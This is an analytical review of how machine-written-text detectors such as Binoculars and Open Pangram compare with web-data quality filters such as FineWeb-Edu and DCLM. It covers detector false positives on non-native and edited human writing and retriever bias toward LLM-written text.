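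Two tests by Hans and colleagues show that the score from their detector, Binoculars, does not measure text quality. Essays by learners of English scored nearly the same before and after someone corrected the grammar, which suggests that this sort of polish has little effect. Random sequences of tokens scored about 1.35, compared with about 1 for ordinary human text, so Binoculars confidently labels as human the kind of gibberish that any quality filter would throw out.

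The conflict remains for some famous human texts. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have largely memorised it. Three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell below the cut-off, and they note that such errors may be undesirable when cleaning a training corpus. A quality filter that favours edited prose would probably keep these texts. But the problem may be limited to passages that models have nearly memorised, since Binoculars was more precise than four other detectors on a benchmark that included Wikipedia articles.

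A still newer method, *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), uses the text itself as the baseline. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence, and measures how the perplexity changes under a small language model. The perplexities of machine texts were closer together before shuffling and further apart afterwards. Sentence order barely affects most quality filters' scores. With CCNet's 5-gram model or DCLM's fastText classifier, shuffling sentences would change the score only where two sentences meet. *Luminol-AIDetect* still uses the level of perplexity to some extent, because one of its five measures is the sum of the perplexities before and after shuffling.

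### Different scoring models

The invented examples assumed one scoring model for both filters. Suppose the quality filter now uses a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia and keeps texts with a perplexity below 400, while the detector uses a large LLM that gives the same perplexities as before. (The Wikipedia figures are invented too. They are higher because a 5-gram model is much worse at prediction.)

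| Text | Wikipedia model | Large LLM | With likelihood detector | With Binoculars ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM article | 250 | 12 | Removed | Removed |
| Careful encyclopaedia entry | 150 | 15 | Removed | Kept |
| Non-native essay | 500 | 20 | Removed | Removed |
| Dialect forum post | 900 | 90 | Removed | Removed |

Nothing is left with the likelihood detector, and only the encyclopaedia entry is left with the ratio. The essay, which was the only text left in the first version of the example, now fails the quality filter in both cases.

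This could happen because errors such as "discuss about the problem" create short sequences that are rare in Wikipedia, which raises the perplexity under the 5-gram model. A large LLM was trained on a lot of writing by learners and can adapt to it after a few sentences, and the essay's plain vocabulary keeps its perplexity under the LLM low. But the opposite could also happen, because a 5-gram model assigns high probability to common words and, unlike an LLM, can't detect that a verb disagrees with a subject ten words earlier. The net effect on a given group of writers has to be measured with the actual models.

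### Classifiers trained on matched texts

Open Pangram, the detector behind several estimates of machine-written text on the web, does not compute perplexity. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained and released it, along with other models, in *EditLens*. They started with product reviews, stories, news and educational web pages that people wrote before LLMs were widespread. They had an LLM write a counterpart to each text, and had LLMs edit human texts using a list of 303 instructions, from fixing mistakes to making the text more descriptive.

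They then measured how much editing had changed each text. One measure was the distance between the original and edited texts in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The other was the number of phrases in the edited text that had a close match in the original. They fine-tuned language models to predict this amount of change from the edited text alone. The best model distinguished purely human texts from those with any AI involvement 94.0% of the time. Open Pangram is a smaller version of that model.

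The matching matters for the comparison with quality filters. As the last section explained, a quality classifier scores a page by how common its features are among good examples relative to the web. For a simple two-way detector, the equivalent is

score(x) = M(x) / (M(x) + H(x))

where M(x) is the probability of the text among the machine examples and H(x) its probability among the human ones. If 20% of the human texts are plain explanations, and the LLM writes a counterpart to each, about 20% of the machine texts will be plain explanations as well. The ratio is then 1 and the score 0.5, which is no evidence either way. In the earlier invented example, a quality classifier gave the same type of page 0.75. Matched training therefore discourages a detector from using topic and genre, which matter a lot to filters for educational value.

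Thai and colleagues also took their educational pages from FineWeb-Edu, so Open Pangram learned to treat pages that a quality classifier had already selected as human. A detector whose only human examples were casual forum posts could easily learn to treat good explanations as machine-written, but Open Pangram's training data included many good explanations labeled as human.

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes a further training step for an earlier commercial detector from the same company. After a first round of training, the developers ran the detector on a large pool of human texts and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They added these to the training set, along with new machine-written counterparts, and trained the detector again. If careful prose was causing false alarms, this step should have taught the detector to find some other difference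 between human and machine text. The false positive rate fell across the types of text they tested, including emails, which they had kept out of training.

Supervised detectors do respond to polish when an LLM did the polishing. *SnapJudge* (2026) compares detection rates on human texts that an LLM had edited:

| Edited texts | EditLens, Llama version | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
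| EditLens test set | 59.3% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| MIRAGE, polished | 70.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| APT-Eval, minor polish | 12.9% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| APT-Eval, major polish | 65.1% | 1.4% | 18.2% |

The comparison in the first row favors EditLens, which was trained on texts of the same kind, but the pattern holds on the other two datasets. If a person writes a page and has an LLM tidy it up, Binoculars will usually pass it and Open Pangram will often flag it. A quality filter may well prefer the tidied version. For such pages, Open Pangram, the supervised detector, is more likely than Binoculars to conflict with the quality filter, even though it doesn't use perplexity.

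Whether this counts as an error depends on what the developer wants to remove. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that the field has no consistent definition of LLM-generated text, and that detectors usually cover only the output of the most common and direct prompts. Performance also varies between LLMs. They cite a study in which Binoculars reached an AUROC of 0.55 on text by Claude, barely better than guessing, and at least 0.88 on text by several other models. Some of the features a detector uses are therefore specific to particular generators and have no obvious connection to writing quality.

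### Which features carry the signal

Several studies from 2026 investigated which properties of a text indicate that a machine wrote it. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, by El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), is the broadest. The researchers computed 284 features, such as the frequency of parts of speech, emotional words and named entities, for texts from 30 LLMs and 10 sources. The LLMs continued human texts from their first 30 words. The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on the features and compared it with other detectors. The figures are F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms, averaged over the human and machine classes.

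| Detector | Same sources and models as in training | New sources and models |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 74.1% | 60.5% |
| Linguistic features | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| Longformer, a neural network | 90.7% | 70.3% |

DCLM and GneissWeb use fastText classifiers to judge quality. Here, a fastText classifier picked up some differences between human and machine text, but few of them held in new material. So the word-level features available to a fastText quality filter are probably not enough for a good general detector, and the better detectors must also use something else.

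El Attar and colleagues then removed one group of features at a time. Only removing the lexical richness features, which measure how varied a text's vocabulary is, consistently hurt performance on unseen families of LLMs. The value of the other groups depended on the LLM and the type of text. Even with all the features, the average F1 fell from 74.1% to 62.4% when the classifier had to detect a family of LLMs missing from its training data. Many of the 30 LLMs are several years old and were not built as chatbots, so the results may not apply well to recent web pages.

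Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, looked at fine-tuned neural detectors instead. They trained a separate detector for each combination of seven LLMs, six styles of prompt and four kinds of text, and tested how well each one worked when the prompt, the LLM or the kind of text changed. For each of 80 linguistic features, they computed

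shift = (human − machine difference in training) − (human − machine difference in testing)

and checked whether larger shifts went with changes in accuracy. In some settings, the correlation was above 0.7 for features such as passive voice or the share of short sentences. Tense and pronouns mattered in others. No feature explained the results everywhere. With 80 features and the usual 5% significance level, about four would pass by chance in each setting unless the researchers corrected for this, so the individual features deserve less weight than the overall finding that detectors rely on different cues in different settings.

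These features differ in how they relate to what quality filters reward. None of the quality filters in the last section measures vocabulary variety directly, although rules against repetition remove the most extreme cases. The two kinds of filter may agree on readability, since Xia and colleagues cite earlier work that found machine text harder to read than human text, and GneissWeb's readability formula penalises text that is hard to read. Xia and colleagues also cite a finding that people use the passive voice more than LLMs do. Scientific and encyclopaedic prose uses it a lot, so a detector that relied on this cue would be less likely to flag text that a Wikipedia-based filter favours.

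Transition words are the best candidate for a shared feature. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27.1 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 20.6 times and "additionally" 6.1 times. None of the study's 14 style measures captures these words, but the detector EditLens can use them because it takes raw text as input. A fastText quality classifier also uses the words in a text. If transition words are more common in its good examples than on the web, they will raise both a page's quality score and its machine-text score. People also use "consequently" in formal prose, but a detector would need more than one such word to flag a page.

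### What detectors do on the same pages

Visokay and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They ran Open Pangram and Binoculars on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, where nearly every flag is a false positive. In total, 5,278 pages were flagged by both detectors, compared with 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated, and the correlation was −0.002. If polished, predictable prose were the main trigger for both detectors, the overlap should have been larger.

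The types of page they wrongly flag differ as well. The table covers pages only in English.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Open Pangram makes more errors on long pages and Binoculars on short ones, so the overall correlation may hide a small overlap among pages of similar length. The rates in the table imply about 1,800 joint flags on English-only pages when length is ignored and about 1,500 when it is taken into account. This difference is too small to support the idea that the same features trigger both detectors.

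Binoculars flags text from .edu and .gov more often than average, and Open Pangram flags it less often. These domains probably contain more edited prose than .com, so this difference would be expected if Binoculars' ratio keeps some of the link between predictability and machine authorship, while matched training removes it from Open Pangram. But the table does not adjust for length or topic. Visokay and colleagues also found that Open Pangram's false positives cluster within websites, which suggests that page templates trigger them and that writing quality has little to do with these errors.

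A better detector can avoid most of these mistakes. Visokay and colleagues also ran Pangram 4, a commercial model, on 20,100 pages from before 2022. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. On RAID, a benchmark of machine-written text, their figures imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of the English texts, compared with 72% for Open Pangram. A filter with so few false positives would remove very little human writing, whatever features it used. However, Pangram 4's developer charges by the word, so running it on billions of pages would be expensive.

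The detectors agree more on machine-written text. The correlation between Open Pangram and Binoculars was 0.27 on RAID and 0.48 on another set of English texts, so text that is easy for one detector to recognise tends to be easy for the other. One reason might be that better-written machine text is easier to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that its detectors were slightly better at finding text from LLMs with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But the highest-rated LLMs also supplied more of the detectors' training data, which could explain the result just as well. The comparison is also between LLMs, so it does not show that a detector is more likely to flag the better of two pages.

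Testing that directly would be fairly easy. A researcher could run a quality classifier on the pre-2022 pages and compare each detector's false positive rates on pages with high and low quality scores. Visokay and colleagues plan to release their page texts with the detector scores, and a fastText quality classifier takes little compute to run.

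## Do quality filters favour machine-written text?

Quality filters conflict with machine-text filters if they score machine-written text above human text. The quality filter then raises the share of machine-written pages, leaving more for the machine-text filter to remove. Some evidence suggests that quality filters do favour machine-written text, since pages tend to score higher after an LLM rewrites them. But most comparisons change the text's style or subject as well as its author, and results differ between classifiers.

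Even a modest preference would matter at current levels of machine-written text. Let m be the share of pages that are machine-written, and suppose such a page is k times as likely to pass the filter as a human-written one. Then

share after filtering = k × m / (k × m + 1 − m)

Visokay and colleagues estimate the machine-written share, m, at 23.6% for August 2026. If a filter keeps machine-written text at twice the rate of human-written text (k = 2), that share rises to 38% after filtering. If it keeps machine-written text at half the rate (k = 0.5), the share falls to 13%. No published study seems to have measured k for ordinary web pages, so the evidence comes from rewritten pages and a few sets of generated text.

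### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

The largest experiment is by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They drew 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had an open LLM, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia, which all rate how educational a page is, normally from 0 to 5.

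| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly pass at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract gives the FineWeb-Edu figure as about 7%.) These percentages are large for a filter that keeps only about 8% of FineWeb's tokens at a threshold of 3. Rewriting might nearly double what gets through, although this compares a share of pages with a share of tokens. The net gain could be smaller because the study counts pages that rose above the threshold but not pages that fell below it.

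One of the pages was a review of a tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version mentions the same chocolate chips and steeping times, but it adds a heading and attributes the opinions to "a user". Rewriting raised the page's score from 0.52 to 2.76, close to the usual threshold. The score for a page inviting readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, while the score for a lesson plan on binary code, which was already 4.17, fell by 0.02.

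It is hard to see how the tea review became more educational, but other pages may deserve part of their gain. The criteria in the prompt behind the FineWeb-Edu ratings include coherence and a clear writing style as well as suitable content, and disorganised pages get fewer points. A filter that scores a tidier version of a messy page higher is therefore doing roughly what its developers asked for.

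Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb into 26 domains, took 20,000 pages from each and repeated the comparison with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The rewritten pages scored higher on average in every domain. In books and literature, almost three-quarters of them scored above the median original. Scores also varied widely by subject, and science pages were among the highest-scoring in either form.

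The researchers also checked the LLM ratings used to train such classifiers. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that classifiers trained on the LLM's ratings also score somewhat higher than people would. But the gap is unlikely to be the same size for the web as a whole. The researchers picked documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then sampled them to cover the LLM's scores evenly. Such a sample contains far more highly rated documents than a random one would, including some that the LLM overrated by chance, so a second group of raters would probably give lower scores on average even if they were no stricter than the LLM in general.

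### Style or authorship?

Every rewritten page in this experiment was both encyclopaedic in style and written by an LLM. The experiment had no human-written pages in Wikipedia style and no LLM rewrites in other styles, so it can't separate the effect of style from the effect of LLM authorship.

Some scores from elsewhere help a little. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Most of its documents consist of a question, a passage of reasoning and an answer. The developers ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 100 English documents from SYNTH and 100 from each of five other corpora:

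| Corpus | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.21 | ± 0.12 |
| FinePDFs | 1.34 | ± 0.15 |
| Common Corpus | 1.49 | ± 0.13 |
| FineWiki (Wikipedia articles) | 1.64 | ± 0.15 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.72 | ± 0.16 |
| SYNTH | 2.23 | ± 0.13 |

FineWeb's 1.21 is very close to the 1.19 that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found, so it seems reasonable to compare the two sets of scores.

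| | Ordinary web style | Encyclopaedic style |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly human-written | About 1.2 | 1.64 |
| LLM-written | Not measured | 1.49 |

Real Wikipedia articles (FineWiki) score 0.43 above FineWeb, a larger gap than the 0.30 that pages gained from rewriting, so encyclopaedic text can score well without an LLM having written it. Part of the 0.43 must come from subject matter, because an encyclopaedia has more articles on topics like volcanoes and fewer product reviews, so it is impossible to work out how much of the 0.30 is due to style. *It's All Training* instead concludes from the same table that the classifier does not favour encyclopaedic text, since FineWiki scores below SYNTH. That is true of the comparison with SYNTH, but FineWiki scores clearly above FineWeb, and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

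SYNTH's lead of 0.59 over FineWiki is harder to explain by encyclopaedic style, since both corpora derive from Wikipedia. SYNTH may score higher because a machine wrote it, or because its format of a question followed by a worked answer looks like teaching material. The choice of topics could also contribute. SYNTH's developers started mainly from articles that Wikipedia's editors list as vital, which are probably closer to a school curriculum than a random article about a village or a footballer. Even SYNTH's mean score is below 3, so many of its documents would probably fail FineWeb-Edu's threshold.

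The empty cell in the table would be easy to fill by having an LLM rewrite the same 100,000 pages in the style of forum posts. If their scores still rose, authorship would matter apart from style, but if they fell, style would be the better explanation.

Another rewriting experiment shows that a page's original quality score may only weakly predict its score after rewriting. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to turn pages that a quality filter would discard into usable training data. They had Llama 3.3 70B identify each page's purpose and write an improved version, which could include new material. For 10,000 pages, they compared the original's score on DCLM's classifier with the new version's score on a similar classifier. The rank correlation was 0.179, where 1 would mean the pages kept the same order and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. They then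 kept the top tenth of the rewritten pages, and 81.7% of these came from originals outside the top tenth. If the two scores had been unrelated, the figure would have been 90%.

The team kept a tenth of the rewritten pages whatever their scores, so this is not evidence that rewritten pages pass more often. It also doesn't show that the classifier responds only to style, because the LLM often had to supply much of the content when a page was short or just a product listing.

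Nguyen and colleagues trained their classifier in a way that suggests a remedy for a bias towards LLM wording. They used DCLM's good examples, some of which GPT-4 wrote, but took their bad examples from the rewritten pages instead of the original crawl. A phrase equally common in the good examples and the rewrites therefore has no effect on the score. Nait Saada and colleagues removed a bias towards short pages in much the same way. It remains to be tested whether using a mixture of human and machine-written bad examples would stop an ordinary web filter from preferring machine text.

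### Scores of generated web text

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared scores for one collection of generated text with scores for real pages. They used each model or classifier separately, so their figures do not measure what a complete pipeline would keep.

| Measure | Generated text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median perplexity | 31 | 42 (FineWeb) |
| Share above DCLM's threshold | 42.6% | 11.2% (English pages from the raw crawl) |
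| FineWeb-Edu score | 1.21 | 1.14 (FineWeb) |

The lower perplexity is typical of machine text, and a perplexity-based quality filter and a likelihood detector would conflict over it.

The two classifiers differ in how highly they rate the generated text. It scores 0.07 higher on FineWeb-Edu's scale, but that gap is no larger than the variation between samples, since FineWeb scored 1.14, 1.19 and 1.21 in three studies. By contrast, the generated text is 3.8 times as likely to pass DCLM's classifier.

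Some of that factor of 3.8 comes from using a raw crawl as the baseline. A raw crawl contains boilerplate and spam that simple rules would normally remove before the classifier runs, so almost any fluent prose should score higher. Genre matters too, because most of the generated text was technical. Still, the result fits the suspicion that DCLM's classifier rewards wording like GPT-4's because it was trained with GPT-4 answers as good examples. A fairer test would compare machine-written and human-written pages on the same topics, after filtering both with the same rules.

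### The dispute over search engines

Researchers who study search have found a similar preference but disagree about its cause. Many search systems use a dense retriever, a model that turns the query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how well their vectors match the query's. Several studies have found that these retrievers rank an LLM's rewrite of a passage above the human original, even though both have the same meaning. Researchers call this source bias.

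Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argue that retrievers favour machine-written text because it has low perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. But it was calculated from averages for each temperature, which hide most of the variation between documents, and a higher temperature may change more than predictability. The comparison still holds authorship constant, since Llama 2 wrote all the versions.

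The team then tried to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from its source, human or LLM. The second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Across six retrievers and three datasets, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, so lower perplexity went with higher relevance scores. Ten of the 18 were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as relatively weak.

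This method depends on the assumption that an LLM's authorship affects relevance scores only through perplexity. Because there are just two sources, the estimate reduces to a ratio:

effect = (mean relevance of LLM texts − mean relevance of human texts) / (mean perplexity of LLM texts − mean perplexity of human texts)

If the LLM versions score 0.6 higher on relevance and 12 lower on perplexity, the estimated effect is −0.05 per unit of perplexity. The estimate would be the same if perplexity had no effect on the retriever's scores and the LLM versions scored higher because of their clearer structure or more explicit use of keywords. The regression therefore can't show whether lower perplexity causes the higher scores, so the temperature experiment is the better evidence.

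Wang and colleagues also offer a mechanism. Most dense retrievers start as BERT-like models, which learn to fill in missing words before they are trained for search. They prove that, under certain conditions, a change to a document's vector that makes the document's words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. One condition is that training for search preserves the match between the model's vectors and its word predictions.

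Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, dispute the explanation. They point out that earlier studies tested retrievers only after fine-tuning, the later stage when a model learns from queries paired with relevant passages. They tested the same retrievers before and after that stage, using two datasets in which every human passage has a counterpart written by Llama 2. The table gives their results for one retriever, Contriever. Each number is how often the human version came first minus how often the LLM version did, as a percentage of the average of the two, so positive numbers mean that human text did better.

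| Fine-tuning data | SciFact (scientific claims) | NQ320K (general questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human version of the test dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Llama 2 version of the test dataset | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The retriever Contriever favoured human text until it was fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and passages. If learning to predict words made retrievers favour low-perplexity text, Contriever should have favoured LLM text from the start. MS MARCO dates from 2016, before LLM text was common, so a retriever can apparently learn to favour LLM text from human-written examples. Xion and Nejdl do not know why some human-written datasets have this effect and others have the opposite effect.

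The evidence that MS MARCO consistently creates the bias comes mostly from Contriever, as results for the other three retrievers are less consistent. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, the four retrievers preferred LLM text in seven of eight tests, but in three of the eight, their preference for LLM text had been even stronger before fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuned models had also become very poor at search. One of the largest preferences, −75.9 on SciFact, comes from a model that ranked the human version first for about 9 of 300 queries (3.0%) and the LLM version first for about 20 (6.7%).

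Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity directly. They reattached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever and used the retriever's vectors to measure the perplexity of each human passage and its LLM counterpart. If retrievers reward predictable text, the version with lower perplexity should usually get the higher relevance score. For Contriever on SciFact, it did so 42.2% of the time before fine-tuning on MS MARCO and 46.1% after, both below the 50% expected by chance.

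That is evidence against the perplexity explanation, but it is not conclusive. Fine-tuning may break the match between a retriever's vectors and BERT's old prediction layer, and the measured perplexities would then mean little. Contriever is also an awkward test case because, when Wang and colleagues used retrievers to predict words, better prediction went with better search results for the other models but not for Contriever. However, Xion and Nejdl also found agreement near chance for E5, a second retriever.

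### What the dispute means for data filters

The FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two from Nvidia are built on a BERT-based embedding model, the same general kind of model as these retrievers. If Wang and colleagues are right, such a classifier could inherit a preference for predictable text from BERT, however carefully the developer chose the pages and ratings for training. A fastText classifier like DCLM's can't inherit a preference this way, because it learns only from its labelled examples. Yet DCLM's classifier strongly favoured the generated text in Zhang's comparison, while FineWeb-Edu's barely did. DCLM's classifier therefore didn't inherit its preference from an earlier language model.

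The two explanations also suggest different repairs. Wang and colleagues correct a retriever by removing the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

corrected score = score − effect × perplexity

Because the effect is usually negative, the correction adds more to the scores of less predictable texts. On the dataset used for the estimate, it brought five of the six retrievers within 10 points of neutral, but it pushed ANCE from −21 to +35, a clear preference for human text. On another dataset, one retriever moved only from −68 to −45.

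In a data filter, the same correction would also change how human-written pages rank against each other. If the effect were −0.01 points per unit of perplexity on a five-point scale, a careful encyclopaedia entry with a perplexity of 15 would gain 0.15 points, a forum post with a perplexity of 90 would gain 0.9, and a page of gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000 would gain 10. A developer would need to remove the gibberish first and cap the correction, which would still lower the scores of predictable human prose relative to less predictable text.

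If Xion and Nejdl are right, the developer should examine the training examples. Avoiding LLM-written examples would remove one obvious source of the preference, but the MS MARCO result suggests that this may not be enough. It is safer to test each finished classifier on human pages and LLM rewrites of them in several styles before using it on a crawl.

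## Does removing machine-written text also remove non-native and careful human writing?

How much human writing a machine-text filter removes depends mainly on the detector it uses. In the best-known test, from 2023, seven detectors flagged most essays by learners of English as machine-written. The strongest commercial detectors of 2026 flag very little human text of any genre, although evaluations rarely include a separate rate for non-native writers. Open detectors that are practical to run on a whole crawl fall in between, wrongly flagging a few per cent of ordinary English pages. One of them flags more than a quarter of pages that mix English with another language.

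### The 2023 study of TOEFL essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on two sets of human essays. One set contained 91 essays for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, which the team took from a Chinese educational forum. The other contained 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven agreed in flagging 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one of the seven flagged 89 of the 91, or 98%. (A review, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), mistakenly gives the 98% as the rate of a single detector.)

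The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues suspected that learners use a smaller range of words, which makes their text easier for a language model to predict. To test this, they had ChatGPT change the word choices in both sets of essays:

| Essays | Instruction to ChatGPT | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | Make the word choices sound more native | 61.2% | 11.8% |
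| US eighth grade | Simplify the words as a non-native writer might | 5.2% | 56.7% |

Perplexity rose in the TOEFL essays and fell in the American ones. These changes are better evidence about vocabulary than the comparison between the two groups, because the topic and the task stay the same. ChatGPT had rewritten the American essays, however, so some of the new flags on them may have been correct. The TOEFL result does not have this problem, because the detectors flagged fewer of those essays after a machine had edited them.

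The team also looked at the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than the others (p = 0.035). With that many abstracts, a p-value this close to the usual 0.05 cut-off suggests the difference is small. A researcher's country is also only a rough guide to their first language.

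With 91 essays, the margin of error for a single detector is about 10 percentage points, which is small next to a gap of 56. A bigger problem is that the two groups differed in age, task and source as well as first language, and people preparing for an exam often learn stock phrases for it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors on Russian text, argues that part of the gap between groups may come from the conditions in which each group usually writes. The detectors were also old. Liang and colleagues note that most of the seven were built on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and that their study did not test newer methods such as DetectGPT.

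### Retests with non-native writers

ETS, the organisation that runs TOEFL, built detectors for essays in the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. A 2024 study by Yang Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, reports that the detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy. It found no evidence of bias against non-native writers. The native and non-native writers took the same test, which removes the main weakness of the 2023 comparison. But these are the developer's own figures for detectors made for one exam, and a web filter has to handle every kind of text in a crawl.

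Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, responded to the 2023 study with its own figures. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the company found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. That may reassure a teacher who marks long essays, but it is less reassuring for a web filter, because Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 46% of the Common Crawl pages in their study population have fewer than 300 words, even after excluding the shortest pages.

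Other researchers still find a bias. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 study in which 16 detection systems labelled learners' essays as machine-written more often. Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's level of English. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark of detector bias, has the material for a well-matched comparison, since it includes school essays from standardised tests and records whether each pupil was still learning English.

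Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, took another approach and compared two versions of the same document. Their data came from Wordvice, a company where native speakers edit English text. It covers 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, each paired with the edited version. The researchers ran 13 open detectors on both. For the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, they treat every flag as a false positive:

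| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four detectors based on token probabilities | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% |
| RoBERTa (built to detect GPT-2) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DiVeye, BiScope and DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2–0.6% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The levels in this table are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform in a pipeline. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off for all of them. A detector that flags everything at 0.5 needs a different cut-off, and Binoculars' near-perfect result may be partly due to the same choice. The study also has no papers by native speakers, so it cannot show whether non-native writers fare worse.

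The change after editing is more informative. Editing more than halved MAGE's false positives and raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter. Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat different changes for the same period, a fall of 13.0 points for MAGE and a rise of 5.4 for Fast-DetectGPT, but the directions agree. Heavier editing moved the scores further, with MAGE's average score falling by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's scores. One of the paper's three authors works for Wordvice, which sells the editing.

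So MAGE is more likely to flag the non-native draft, while Fast-DetectGPT is more likely to flag the polished version. The Fast-DetectGPT result seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found that more native-sounding English led to fewer flags. The results probably differ because the two kinds of editing changed different things. In Liang's study, ChatGPT replaced common words with rarer ones, which made the text less predictable. The human editors also corrected grammar, and an error is often the least predictable part of a sentence. If this is right, a probability-based detector is most likely to flag human text that uses plain words and contains no mistakes, which good writers may produce when they write for learners.

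### Careful prose and other genres

Two independent evaluations tested commercial detectors on text written before ChatGPT. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words, written by 99 well-known writers before 2022. The table gives the detectors' false positive rates.

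| Human text | Tested by | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific writing | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Blogs and newsletters | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Fiction | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Novels | Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| News | Jabarian and Imas | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | Jabarian and Imas | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
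| Amazon reviews | Jabarian and Imas | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Most of these detectors' errors are on short, casual reviews rather than on scientific papers and news, which should have the highest error rates if the detectors mistook careful prose for machine writing. The reviews are probably flagged more often because a short text gives a detector less evidence. The exception is Originality.ai, which flagged 16 of 165 passages of fiction and only one of 165 from scientific papers.

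The two halves of the table are not fully comparable. Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict, whereas Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off for each genre that best separated human from machine text in their own sample, which overstates the detectors' accuracy. The detectors may also have been trained on some of the novels in that sample, which come from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books. Epoch AI's zero error rates come from small samples. Finding no errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more because the passages come from only 99 writers.

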